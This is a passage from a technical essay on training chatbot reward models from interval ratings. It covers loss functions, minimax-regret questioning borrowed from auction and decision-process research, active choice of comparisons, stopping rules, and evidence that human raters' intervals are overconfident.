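where d is again r(A) − r(B). If "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer A, the loss is lowest at a difference of about 1.1. Each label thus has a single target, much as the midpoint loss does. The method assumes that labels are right on average, even if individual raters are not.

To test it, they used a large reward model to calculate the probability that one answer was better than another, then generated labels from that probability at several levels of detail. They trained two small language models as reward models and measured how often each picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test that was separate from the training data:

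| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a third level for answers that are about equally good. This is encouraging for coarse bounds, but the program that generated the labels made them right on average, and labels from real raters may not be.

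Afsharrad and colleagues used labels from real people. Their two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, have seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Earlier methods relied on numbers that developers chose by hand, such as subtracting 3 from the predicted lead for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues instead treated each level as a range of differences and let training find the cut-offs:

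P(level) = sigmoid(upper cut-off − d) − sigmoid(lower cut-off − d)

This is the censored likelihood for a bounded difference, except that the bounds are the same for everyone and come from the data instead of the rater. They trained three language models on each dataset and scored them on two benchmarks. The best version of their method had the highest average in 7 of the 12 comparisons with three older methods and two other versions of their own. It tied for last in one, so its advantage is inconsistent.

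The reward model trained on intervals predicted the strength of preferences much better than older methods did. It came within one level of the human label on 72.5% of 448 new examples, compared with 48.7% for the best older method, even after cut-offs were fitted to that method's finished rewards. This is a good reason to use bounds during training instead of adding them afterwards.

Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels by one level to imitate raters with a biased sense of the scale. Performance hardly changed even when they moved every label, because the cut-offs adjusted. Cut-offs shared by all raters can correct a bias they all have, but this test doesn't show what happens if one rater is consistently strict and another generous.

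### Rating one item at a time

Robotics researchers have tested ratings of single items, which are closer to interval ratings than comparisons are. For White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, people watched short clips of a simulated robot and put each one in a class such as "bad" or "good". The model assigns each class a lower bound L and an upper bound U on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability that a rater chooses a class is proportional to

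e^(−k(R − L)(R − U))

where R is the predicted total reward for the clip and k reflects how consistent the rater is. The exponent is highest when R is halfway between the bounds. To set the bounds, the program sorts the clips by predicted reward and matches the rater's own proportions. If she calls 30 of 100 clips bad, the boundary of "bad" goes halfway between the 30th and 31st lowest predictions. This adapts to strict and generous raters without an offset.

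Twenty people each spent 30 minutes sorting clips into two rating classes and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips. Robots trained on the ratings did about as well as those trained on the comparisons, or better. People gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison involved two clips, though, so they watched more clips per minute when comparing. With long chatbot answers, most of the time saved by rating might well come from reading one answer instead of two.

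More precise ratings were not always better. In one test of two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to use many classes consistently.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) later trained a model to predict ratings as both classes and numbers, and to learn how much weight to give each. This worked better than using either alone with a fixed weight.

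In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) object that White and colleagues' loss pulls every clip in a class towards the same midpoint, even though some "good" clips are better than others. They prove that the loss can therefore reject the rater's true reward function. Their method, R4, uses only the order of the classes. At each step it takes one clip from each class, ranks them by predicted reward, and averages the squared differences between rank and class. If clips from classes 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

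If the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the true reward function, R4's best solutions are exactly the functions that put the classes in the right order. Kharyal and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the method never rules out a function that the ratings allow. It also means that the ratings only partially identify the reward function. A function that puts "good" 1 point above "bad" and one that puts it 5 points above are equally good solutions, although they could lead to very different chatbots.

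They tested R4 with eight people, who rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. Participants could choose how many classes to use, add new ones at either end and skip clips they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 classes. The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings per person for each task, then trained robots with them:

| Average final score (higher is better) | R4 | White and colleagues' method |
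|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, 7 raters | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopping robot, 6 raters | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The study is small, but it shows that reward models can learn from people who use the scale in very different ways. Each model learned from only one person's ratings, though, so none had to reconcile different uses of the scale. A chatbot developer would usually want one reward model for all raters.

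None of these experiments tested intervals that raters chose themselves. Kharyal and colleagues came closest by letting people choose the classes, but each clip went into one class, and a rater who was unsure could only guess or skip it. Pukdee and colleagues generated their intervals from values they already knew, as Lubin and colleagues did for their bidders. It is therefore unclear whether the width of a rater's interval would help train a reward model. A developer could find out by collecting one set of intervals, training a reward model with each of the four losses, and checking which model best predicts other raters' comparisons.

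### Signs that training has gone wrong

A reward model can have a low total loss and still be bad, especially with the zero-inside loss. If one value lies inside every interval, a model that gives every answer that value has a loss of zero. For example, intervals of 4 to 8, 3 to 7 and 5 to 9 all contain 6. Liu, Pan and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained only on ties, and accuracy on RewardBench fell to 44% for one model and 49% for the other. With three-quarters ties and one-quarter clear preferences, accuracy was about the same as with no ties. A developer can probably use many wide intervals as long as enough narrow ones separate good answers from bad.

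A less obvious sign is predictions clustered at the edges of their intervals. Suppose all predictions start near 5. Under the zero-inside loss, the prediction for an answer rated 7 to 9 rises only to 7, and the prediction for one rated 2 to 4 falls only to 4. The model then puts the answers 3 points apart, although the midpoints of their intervals are 5 points apart. The developer can detect this by calculating where each prediction falls between its bounds. If good answers are mostly near their lower bounds and bad answers near their upper bounds, the model is probably understating the differences. The censored likelihood should reduce the problem because it keeps pulling predictions inwards.

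Training may also neglect the answers with wide intervals. Raters will probably be least sure about difficult subjects such as medicine and law, so a reward model could learn mainly from easy questions and still have a low average loss. The developer should collect some comparisons on the answers with wide intervals, keep them out of training, and measure the model's accuracy on them separately. With the midpoint loss, the warning sign is instead that answers raters were unsure about all get scores near 5, whatever they contain.

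Finally, one rater's scale may dominate if she rates far more answers than the others, or if she gives much narrower intervals, which count for more under the censored likelihood whether or not her confidence is justified. Using all pairs of a rater's answers increases the imbalance in the number of ratings, because a rater with 100 answers contributes 4,950 pairs and one with 10 contributes 45. To check whether one scale dominates, the developer can average the gap between prediction and midpoint for each rater. If the average is close to zero for one rater and well above or below zero for most of the others, the model has learned her scale. R4 has a similar weakness with individual clips. Some participants put only one clip in a class, and because R4 draws a clip from every class at each step, that clip would appear in every training step.

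## How to choose which ratings to tighten and when to stop

To decide which follow-up questions to ask, a developer can calculate how much each possible choice might lose. Suppose a rater has given intervals for three answers to the same prompt, and the developer has to choose one:

| Answer | Interval | Maximum regret if the developer chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 to 9 | 8 − 6 = 2, if B turns out to be an 8 |
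| B | 5 to 8 | 9 − 5 = 4, if A turns out to be a 9 |
| C | 0 to 4 | 9 − 0 = 9, if A turns out to be a 9 |

A choice's maximum regret is the most it could lose against the best alternative, over all values the bounds allow. To find it, we put the chosen answer at its lower bound and every other answer at its upper bound. A has the smallest maximum regret, 2, so the minimax regret is 2 and A is the best choice for now.

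Narrowing C's interval would be wasted effort, even though it is the widest. C is worth at most 4 and A is worth at least 6, so no reply about C can make it the winner or change A's regret.

A question about A is more useful. Suppose the developer asks, "Is A at least a 7.5?" If the rater says yes, A's regret falls from 2 to 8 − 7.5 = 0.5. If she says no, A could still be a 6 and B an 8, so A's regret stays at 2. B's regret falls from 4 to 2.5, because A must now be below 7.5.

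The "no" hasn't reduced the minimax regret, but it makes the next question more useful. Suppose the developer then asks whether B is at least a 6.5. If the answer is yes, B becomes the better choice, with a regret of 7.5 − 6.5 = 1. If it is no, A remains the better choice, with a regret of 6.5 − 6 = 0.5. A developer who would accept a loss of 1 point can therefore stop after at most two questions, without learning more about C.

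A direct comparison of A and B would have reduced the regret to zero at once. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, under broad conditions, when a question asks a person to pick the best of several options, the best set of options to ask about is also the best set to recommend. If the developer could show users two of the three answers and let them choose, the best two would be A and B. Threshold questions are still needed when the size of the difference matters.

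### Regret over a whole policy

A policy makes many decisions, and some matter more because they come up more often. Regan and Boutilier worked out how to allow for this in the research on threshold questions described earlier, which they first presented in 2009. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model of a system that acts repeatedly. At each step the system is in some situation, takes an action, earns a reward and moves to a new situation with a known probability. The user's rewards are unknown except for bounds. The value of a policy f is

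value of f = sum of f(s, a) × r(s, a) over all situations s and actions a

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and f(s, a) measures how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. The definitions of regret then carry over:

regret of f under r = value of the best policy under r − value of f under r

maximum regret of f = the largest regret of f under any r that the bounds allow

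minimax regret = the smallest maximum regret of any policy

If the minimax regret is 3, the policy that achieves it is at most 3 worse than the best policy, whatever the true rewards are.

Most earlier work on uncertain decision processes used maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst case and tends to be too cautious. Suppose answer X is worth between 6 and 6.5 and answer Y between 5 and 10. Maximin picks X because its lower bound is higher. Minimax regret picks Y because Y can be at most 1.5 points worse than X, while X could be 4 points worse than Y.

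### Which gap to halve

Regan and Boutilier always put the threshold at the midpoint of an interval, and compared two rules for choosing the interval. "Halve the largest gap" picks the widest interval. The "current solution" rule multiplies each interval's width by how often a policy uses that reward, and picks the interval with the largest result. It does this multiplication for both the policy with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that could beat it by the most, and uses the larger of the two results for each interval. In the three-answer example, "halve the largest gap" starts with C. The "current solution" rule gives C a weight of zero, because the current solution is A and its strongest rival is B.

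How often users ask a question also matters. Suppose 90 of every 100 users ask a common question, and the chatbot's usual answer is rated between 7 and 8. The other 10 ask a rare question, and the usual answer is rated between 2 and 8. Weighted by number of users, the gaps are 90 × 1 = 90 and 10 × 6 = 60, so the developer should ask about the answer to the common question first, although its interval is much narrower.

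Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 randomly generated problems with 10 situations and 5 actions each, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution rule, maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or less than two per reward. The policy was close to the best one after fewer than 50 questions, and most of the remaining questions served to prove how good it was. The program asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few important ones.

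At the end, 67.8% of the total interval width remained under the current-solution rule and 15.6% under the widest-gap rule. The widest-gap rule left less width because halving the widest interval always removes the most width per question, but it reduced regret more slowly. A developer therefore shouldn't judge progress by how narrow the ratings have become.

They also tried a more realistic problem, dividing computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Each question required an intensive simulation to find the value of a particular allocation. The problem had 900 rewards, and regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 106 different rewards, or 12% of the total. When the program used maximin to choose the policy and the questions, its questions covered about 68% of the rewards. The program needed fewer questions partly because it assumed that a server never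 does worse with more resources, which is much like free disposal.

The current-solution rule has no guarantee of being the fastest. In *Regret-Based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-Based Decision Problems*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2005) had already found that, on problems such as configuring a product, rules of thumb needed far fewer questions in practice than an algorithm that provably reduces regret quickly. Weng and Zanuttini (2013) do have a guarantee for their method of comparing collections of rewards, described in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*. The method asks a question only when planning can't continue without one, and the number of questions is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas a combinatorial auction can need exponentially many.

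### Computing regret in time for the next question

Regan and Boutilier's simulated users never gave a wrong answer, but with their method a single wrong answer could permanently exclude the true reward. In *Possibilistic preference elicitation by minimax regret*, Adam and Destercke (2021) developed a version that can detect such errors while keeping the guarantees.

The other difficulty is computing time. The calculation is like a game in which one side picks a policy and an adversary picks the rewards that make it look worst. The program starts with a short list of reward functions the adversary could pick and finds the best policy against them. It then searches for the reward function that would hurt that policy most, adds it to the list and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. The search is the slow part, and computing minimax regret exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is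 fast on every large problem.

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) addresses this problem by first listing the nondominated policies, those that are best under at least one reward function within the bounds. The adversary only has to choose from this list. The full list can be very long. In problems with 64 situations, it averaged 10 policies when the reward had four unknown parts and 6,116 when it had eight, and the longer list took about 22 hours to compute. But a partial list was usually good enough. With 256 situations and six unknown parts, 500 policies gave the minimax regret to within 2%, in less than half a second per calculation. Finding those 500 took under two hours and could be done before the first question.

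Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, then updated the partial list while waiting for each reply, replacing policies that the latest bounds had ruled out with new ones. They tested this on a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The 12 unknown rewards reflected how a caregiver weighs finishing the task against delay and intrusive prompts. With the updated list, the program cut regret to 20% of its starting level after about 12 simulated questions and found the best policy after about 60. With a fixed list, it took almost 35 questions to reach 20% and stopped improving at about 18%.

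The questions stopped when the calculated regret plus the largest possible error from using a partial list fell below a tolerance. A chatbot developer would also have to allow for approximation error, but could not use the same method. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, by Regan and Boutilier (2011), reduces the work further when the total reward is a sum of separate parts, but a neural reward model has no short list of parts to ask about.

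### Bounds for answers nobody has rated

A reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so researchers estimate how uncertain it is about each score. A common method is to train an ensemble, meaning several models that make separate predictions. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, use small networks that share one language model, and calculate

lower bound = average prediction − k × standard deviation

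upper bound = average prediction + k × standard deviation

where k is a number the developer chooses. If five networks give an answer 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is 0.63. With k = 2, the bounds are about 5.7 and 8.3.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) train one network instead of several, then measure how sharply its loss rises when its final-layer parameters move away from their fitted values. If the loss barely changes, a wide range of parameters fits the data about equally well, so the scores are uncertain. This method, called a Laplace approximation, takes little computation here because the final layer has only about 512 parameters. A newer method, described in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik,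 2026), updates the uncertainty estimate as each comparison arrives. In control tasks, it needed fewer comparisons and less computing time than other Bayesian methods, and it estimated uncertainty more accurately. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several approaches and reports that the starting model also matters. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models and would probably have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling.

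Unlike the bounds in an auction, these estimates can all miss in the same direction, because networks trained on the same ratings can make the same mistake. The true value may then lie well outside their range. An auctioneer never needs to restore a pruned allocation, but a developer who drops an answer because its estimated upper bound is too low should be ready to bring it back.

An ensemble can also miss the uncertainty that raters report. Suppose every rater gives an answer the interval from 5 to 9, and the developer trains all the networks on midpoints. The networks will all predict a score near 7, so the ensemble's range will be very narrow. A better approach might be to train one ensemble to predict raters' lower bounds and another to predict their upper bounds, then widen the resulting interval where the networks disagree.

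### Choosing comparisons by what they could settle

The closest recent equivalent of the current-solution rule is in Zhao and Jun (2026), *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. For each pair of answers, they estimate a lower and an upper bound on the difference in reward. Many existing methods ask about the pair with the widest range, but a wide range doesn't matter if it lies entirely on one side of zero, because the order is already clear. Zhao and Jun instead choose the pair with the most remaining uncertainty:

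remaining uncertainty = the smaller of (−lower bound) and (upper bound)

In the three-answer example this gives:

| Pair | Difference in reward | Width | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −2 to 4 | 6 | 2 |
| A − C | 2 to 9 | 7 | −2 |
| B − C | 1 to 8 | 7 | −1 |

Choosing by width would mean asking about C, but Zhao and Jun's rule picks A and B. The remaining uncertainty is 2, the same as the minimax regret from the start of the section. Choosing A risks losing 2 and choosing B risks losing 4, so a sensible developer chooses A. Remaining uncertainty and minimax regret are equal for any pair whose order is in doubt.

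Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer comparisons than choosing by width. They analyse a case with d unrelated pairs, where the rewards in one pair differ by a small amount, ε, and those in every other pair differ by 1. Choosing by width takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons, and their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report needing fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets.

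However, they keep asking until the order of every pair is clear, and near-ties take far more comparisons to resolve. A difference of 0.01 takes about a hundred times as many as a difference of 0.1. A developer who stops at a regret of 0.5 avoids these extra comparisons. Zhao and Jun object to judging a reward model only by whether it finds the best answer, because it might then confuse the second-best with the third. Their objection is a good reason to check more than the top answer but a weak reason to resolve near-ties, since a policy will give two nearly equal answers similar probabilities whichever one the model ranks higher.

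*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts a simpler rule from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores. Its method, Swiss InfoGain, pairs the items with the highest p × (1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that one item beats the other. The product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning.

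They tested Swiss InfoGain in simulations with 100 items that had hidden values. With around 550 comparisons, its estimates matched the hidden values more closely than those of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same number of random pairs. Over a wider range of budgets, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and the model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat it. However, each round depends on the previous one, so raters can't do all the comparisons at once.

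The formula also can't separate two answers known to be equally good from two answers about which nothing is known, because p is close to one half in both cases. A range for the difference can. Another comparison is hardly worth asking for if the range runs from −0.1 to 0.1, but it probably is if the range runs from −4 to 4. Swiss InfoGain also doesn't generalise beyond the fixed set of items it ranks, so Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present it as a way to collect better data for a reward model, not as a replacement for one.

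Cercola and colleagues did train a reward model as they went. For each prompt, their program picks an answer that is probably the best, then a rival that is either strong or very uncertain, with a setting α that controls the balance. They used a small language model with 70 million parameters and measured how often the reward model agreed with the annotator on new pairs:

| Comparisons used for training | Random pairs | Best setting of α |
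|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 63.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The improvement is encouraging but uncertain, because the annotator was another reward model and the second row comes from a single run. The model trained on random pairs also did slightly worse with more data, which suggests a lot of noise.

### Good questions and good training data

The best question for a decision may not be the best example to train on. Melikidze and colleagues compared several ways of choosing pairs, using answers from 30 language models to the same set of prompts. A large language model judged the pairs. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset in two ways. One turned it into a reward model, and the other fine-tuned it as a chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. These were the improvements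 over the starting model on standard benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect score:

| How the program chose each pair | Reward model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| The comparison with the most uncertain result | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two answers that each have a good chance of being the best | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| The largest gap that the bounds allow | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Looking for the best answer worked worse than choosing at random because it often paired two strong answers, which gave the model little to learn from. Choosing pairs with the largest possible gap worked best. A chatbot trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the original dataset.

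In the three-answer example, A and C have the largest possible gap, 9 − 0 = 9. A developer choosing between the answers would skip this comparison because its result is already certain. But it is a clear example of a good answer and a bad one, and a reward model needs such examples to score answers to other prompts.

Interval ratings may avoid this conflict. Once a rater has put A between 6 and 9 and C between 0 and 4, the developer can train on that contrast without further questions and use the follow-up questions to compare A and B. Melikidze and colleagues started with no ratings, so their program had to use comparisons to find clear contrasts.

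Choosing carefully may also not be worth the effort. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots with up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of their own answers. Their selection method picked the prompts for which the chatbot's answer was least certain, then the pairs with the largest estimated gap between the two answers. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of choosing, labelling and training took about 20 times as long.

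This seems to contradict the benefit that Melikidze and colleagues found from large gaps. It may be because 30 different models produce a much wider range of answers than one chatbot does, so there are larger gaps to find. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and it did help in some fragile cases. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter model to be harmless, random selection cut its average score on general tests by about 10 to 12 percentage points, depending on the judge, while the method left it almost unchanged. The random runs varied widely because a few of them collapsed.

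Extra computing time also matters less when the raters are people instead of the cheap model judges that Oh and colleagues used. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to check a claim about dosage, it is worth using a lot of computation to avoid asking unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues point out that the developer can also choose whom to ask. It would make sense to send the dosage question to the pharmacist and a question about tone to anyone. But the developer should still send some randomly chosen answers to raters, to check the selection rule and because random selection has proved hard to beat.

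### Why the auction's stopping rule fails

An auctioneer can stop once the best allocation is certain because the items for sale don't change. A chatbot has far too many possible answers to list, and training changes which ones it gives.

Suppose the rater says that A is at least a 7.5, so A's maximum regret is 0.5 and the developer stops tightening ratings. The developer then trains the policy, which starts to produce a new answer, D, and the reward model gives D a high score. D has more warnings than any answer the raters have seen, so a reasonable range for it might be 5 to 10. If the developer keeps A, it could now lose 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 points. If it switches to D, it could lose 9 − 5 = 4. The earlier calculation was correct for A, B and C, but it didn't include D.

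Training pushes the policy towards high scores, so the new answers are not a random sample either. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the policy could give any of 1,000 answers that all deserve a 6, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 9.2 on average, which is 3.2 points more than that answer deserves.

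*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the underlying problem a reward-model generalization gap, meaning a difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and on the trained policy's answers. For example, if raters tended to prefer longer answers, the model may have learned to reward length, and the policy may then produce answers much longer than any the raters judged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually worsen results according to a more reliable one, even while the imperfect model's scores keep rising.

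Collecting more ratings at the start doesn't necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the standard method may miss the best policy even with unlimited data if all of it comes from the model as it was before training. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model with more weight on old examples that resemble the policy's current answers. This needs no new ratings, so it is useful between rounds, but it adds no information about kinds of answers that raters have never seen.

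### A stopping rule for a policy that keeps changing

The developer therefore has to keep asking about new answers. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues did a version of this, as *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes. They collected new answers from their best policy so far, had people judge them and trained a new reward model on the results. Adding regret to this cycle gives a rule for when to end it:

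1. Take a fresh sample of real users' prompts and have the current policy write several answers to each.
2. For each prompt, ask raters for intervals on the new answers with the highest predicted scores, on one new answer chosen at random, and on the best answer from earlier rounds, if there is one.
3. Calculate the policy's maximum regret on each prompt.
4. Where the regret is above a set tolerance, ask comparisons and threshold questions until it falls below the tolerance or the raters can't be more precise.
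5. If the average regret is now below the tolerance, stop and keep this policy. Otherwise, retrain the reward model on all the ratings, train the policy again and return to step 1.

Step 2 includes a random answer because the reward model may underrate some good answers, which raters would otherwise never see. Using real prompts in step 1 has the same effect as the weights in the current-solution rule, because common questions appear more often in the sample.

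Step 3 has to allow for the fact that a policy doesn't always give the same answer. If it gives answer i with probability p(i), and the bounds on that answer are l(i) and u(i), then its regret against always giving answer j is at most

(1 − p(j)) × u(j) − the sum of p(i) × l(i) over all answers i other than j

and its maximum regret is the largest of these figures. Suppose a policy gives A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%, with the original intervals. Against B, it could lose 0.75 × 8 − 0.7 × 6 − 0.05 × 0 = 1.8 points on average. Against A, it could lose 0.3 × 9 − 0.25 × 5 − 0.05 × 0 = 1.45. Its maximum regret is therefore 1.8, slightly lower than the 2 for always giving A, because sometimes giving B reduces the loss if B is better. In practice the developer can treat the rated answers as standing for the policy's whole output, provided that the high-scoring ones don't count for more than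 their share.

If the rater then says that A is at least a 7.5, the regret against B falls to 0.75, but the regret against A stays at 1.45. More questions about A's lower bound won't reduce it, because the remaining risk is that A is excellent and the policy gives something worse 30% of the time. Tightening B might reduce it a little, but if A is much better, only more training can fix the problem. This is why the rule puts tightening before retraining.

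The tolerance should be at least as large as the typical change in raters' scores when they see the same answer again, or the process may never end. A low average can hide a few dangerous answers, so the developer should check the worst cases separately. If none of 300 randomly chosen prompts has a regret above 3 points, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar prompts do. Rare but serious subjects, such as overdoses, need their own sample and probably a lower tolerance.

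Nobody seems to have tested this rule as a whole, and it provides weaker assurance than an auction's proof because it relies on a sample of prompts and compares the policy only with answers that raters have seen. It also applies only to the policy that produced those answers. If the developer trains that policy further, even with the same reward model, its answers will shift again and someone will have to rate a new batch.

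## Whether raters can give intervals that hold

Every regret calculation so far has treated the raters' bounds as correct. The auction procedures rely on three assumptions: each bidder has a true value for every bundle, effort brings the bidder closer to that value, and the stated bounds always contain it. Researchers built all three into their simulated bidders, but real people often don't meet them. Reward learning already makes the first assumption. Conitzer and colleagues note that standard methods suppose a ground-truth reward that people's preferences reflect with some noise.

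### What one wrong bound can do

Suppose a rater puts answer A between 6 and 9 and answer B between 5 and 6. A's lower bound is as high as B's upper bound, so strict pruning removes B. But A contains an error that the rater missed, and it deserves a 5.5, while B deserves a 6. The developer has permanently discarded the better answer. A's computed maximum regret is also zero, so none of the rules for choosing questions would lead back to B.

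The damage does have a limit, because B can be better than A only by as much as the bounds were wrong:

true B − true A ≤ excess in A's lower bound + shortfall in B's upper bound

Here the limit is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and it doesn't build up over several rounds of pruning. If answer C later eliminates A, only the errors in B's upper bound and C's lower bound affect how much better B could be than C. A developer can therefore tolerate bounds that miss by half a point. But if the mistake in answer A is a fatal dose and A deserves a 0, the loss is 6 points.

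The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of answers. If each interval has a 50% chance of containing the true rating, and misses are independent, all five intervals for a prompt will be right only 3% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, all five will be right 59% of the time. Many misses would not affect pruning, since it uses only the winner's lower bound and the losers' upper bounds, but the auctioneer's proof no longer holds.

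### How often stated intervals contain the truth

Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the value they are meant to capture. Psychologists measure it with questions that have known answers, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. They ask people for a low and a high figure that they are, say, 90% sure the answer falls between. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that people's intervals contained the answer much less often than people said they would, mainly because the intervals were too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

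Expertise doesn't seem to help much. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in a paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half. They also reviewed earlier studies of professionals:

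| Who gave the intervals | What they estimated | Stated confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and IT professionals | Percentages | 90% | 41% |
| Students and IT professionals | Quantities | 90% | 39% |
| Advertising, petroleum and money management professionals | Facts in their own field | 90 or 95% | 40 to 60% |
| Currency experts and novices | Exchange rates | 90% | 40 to 56% |
| Auditors, after detailed training in giving probabilities | Account balances | 98% | 93% |

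On the percentage questions, experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth than novices' did, but they were also narrower. The two effects roughly cancelled, leaving coverage at 44% for experts and 41% for novices. On the quantity questions, coverage was 43% for experts and 36% for novices. So a pharmacist's interval for a medical answer would probably be more informative than another rater's, but not much safer to prune with. A developer could easily overlook this. When McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for percentages, the students expected experts' coverage to be about 75%.

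The auditors did much better, perhaps because of their training and the chance to revise their answers. Feedback alone may not be enough. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968 by experienced people who received regular feedback. They were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reached a milder conclusion about the same survey. It found that forecasters' stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors on average, but only for horizons of up to a year.

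None of these people were rating chatbots, and the evidence applies most directly to the part of a rating that depends on facts, such as whether a claim about dosage is right. Overconfidence is harder to define for a judgement of tone, because there is no answer key.

### Changing the question to get wider intervals

How a form asks for an interval greatly affects how often the interval contains the right answer. In one experiment, people's 80% intervals contained it 39% of the time when they gave the range all at once and 57% when they considered each end separately. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that overconfidence almost vanished when people judged how likely a given interval was to contain the answer instead of producing their own. A developer could ask raters, "How likely is it that a full check would put this answer between 7 and 9?"

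Haran developed a method that divides the whole range of possible values into sections and has people give the probability of each. This reduced the bias and sometimes eliminated it. A rater might give 10% to scores from 4 to 6, 30% to scores from 6 to 8 and 60% to scores from 8 to 10. Seeing the low scores on the form may remind her that they are possible. However, on a scale with five sections, she has to fill in five numbers instead of two.

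People may give narrow intervals because they are trying to be useful. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that one person values at $480,000 to $520,000 and another at $200,000 to $800,000. If it sells for $525,000, many people would still prefer the narrow estimate, even though it missed the price. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* similarly argues that people give intervals narrower than their real 90% ones because narrow intervals are usually more useful in everyday life. It also mentions unpublished findings that people asked for 20% intervals make them too wide, so people may respond only weakly to the percentage in the instructions. On this view, raters need to know that the developer will use their bounds to rule answers out, and that a narrow interval that misses the true value does more harm than a wide one.

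A developer could instead stretch every interval by a fixed factor, such as 2.5 if intervals are 40% as wide as they should be. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical fix works consistently, though he thinks that changing how people approach the question might help a lot. Stretching would also remove many clear results. An answer rated 7 to 9 clearly beats one rated 4 to 6, but the stretched intervals, 5.5 to 10 and 2.5 to 7.5, overlap.

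### Whether a follow-up question brings people closer

Economists have tested a method much like tightening in double-bounded surveys, which put a money value on public goods such as a cleaner lake. The interviewer asks, "Would you pay $50?" If the person says yes, the interviewer asks about a higher price, and if not, about a lower one. Someone who would pay $50 but not $65 has a value between the two.

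The second question makes the results more precise, as Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen showed in 1991. Suppose people's values are normally distributed around $50 with a known standard deviation of $20, and the survey is meant to estimate the average. If the first price is $50 and the follow-ups are about $36.50 and $63.50, then 100 people who answer both questions provide as much information as 135 who answer only the first. The gain is larger when the first price is badly chosen. With a first price of $80 and follow-ups of $50 and $95, 100 people who answer both questions provide as much information as about 276 who answer only the first.

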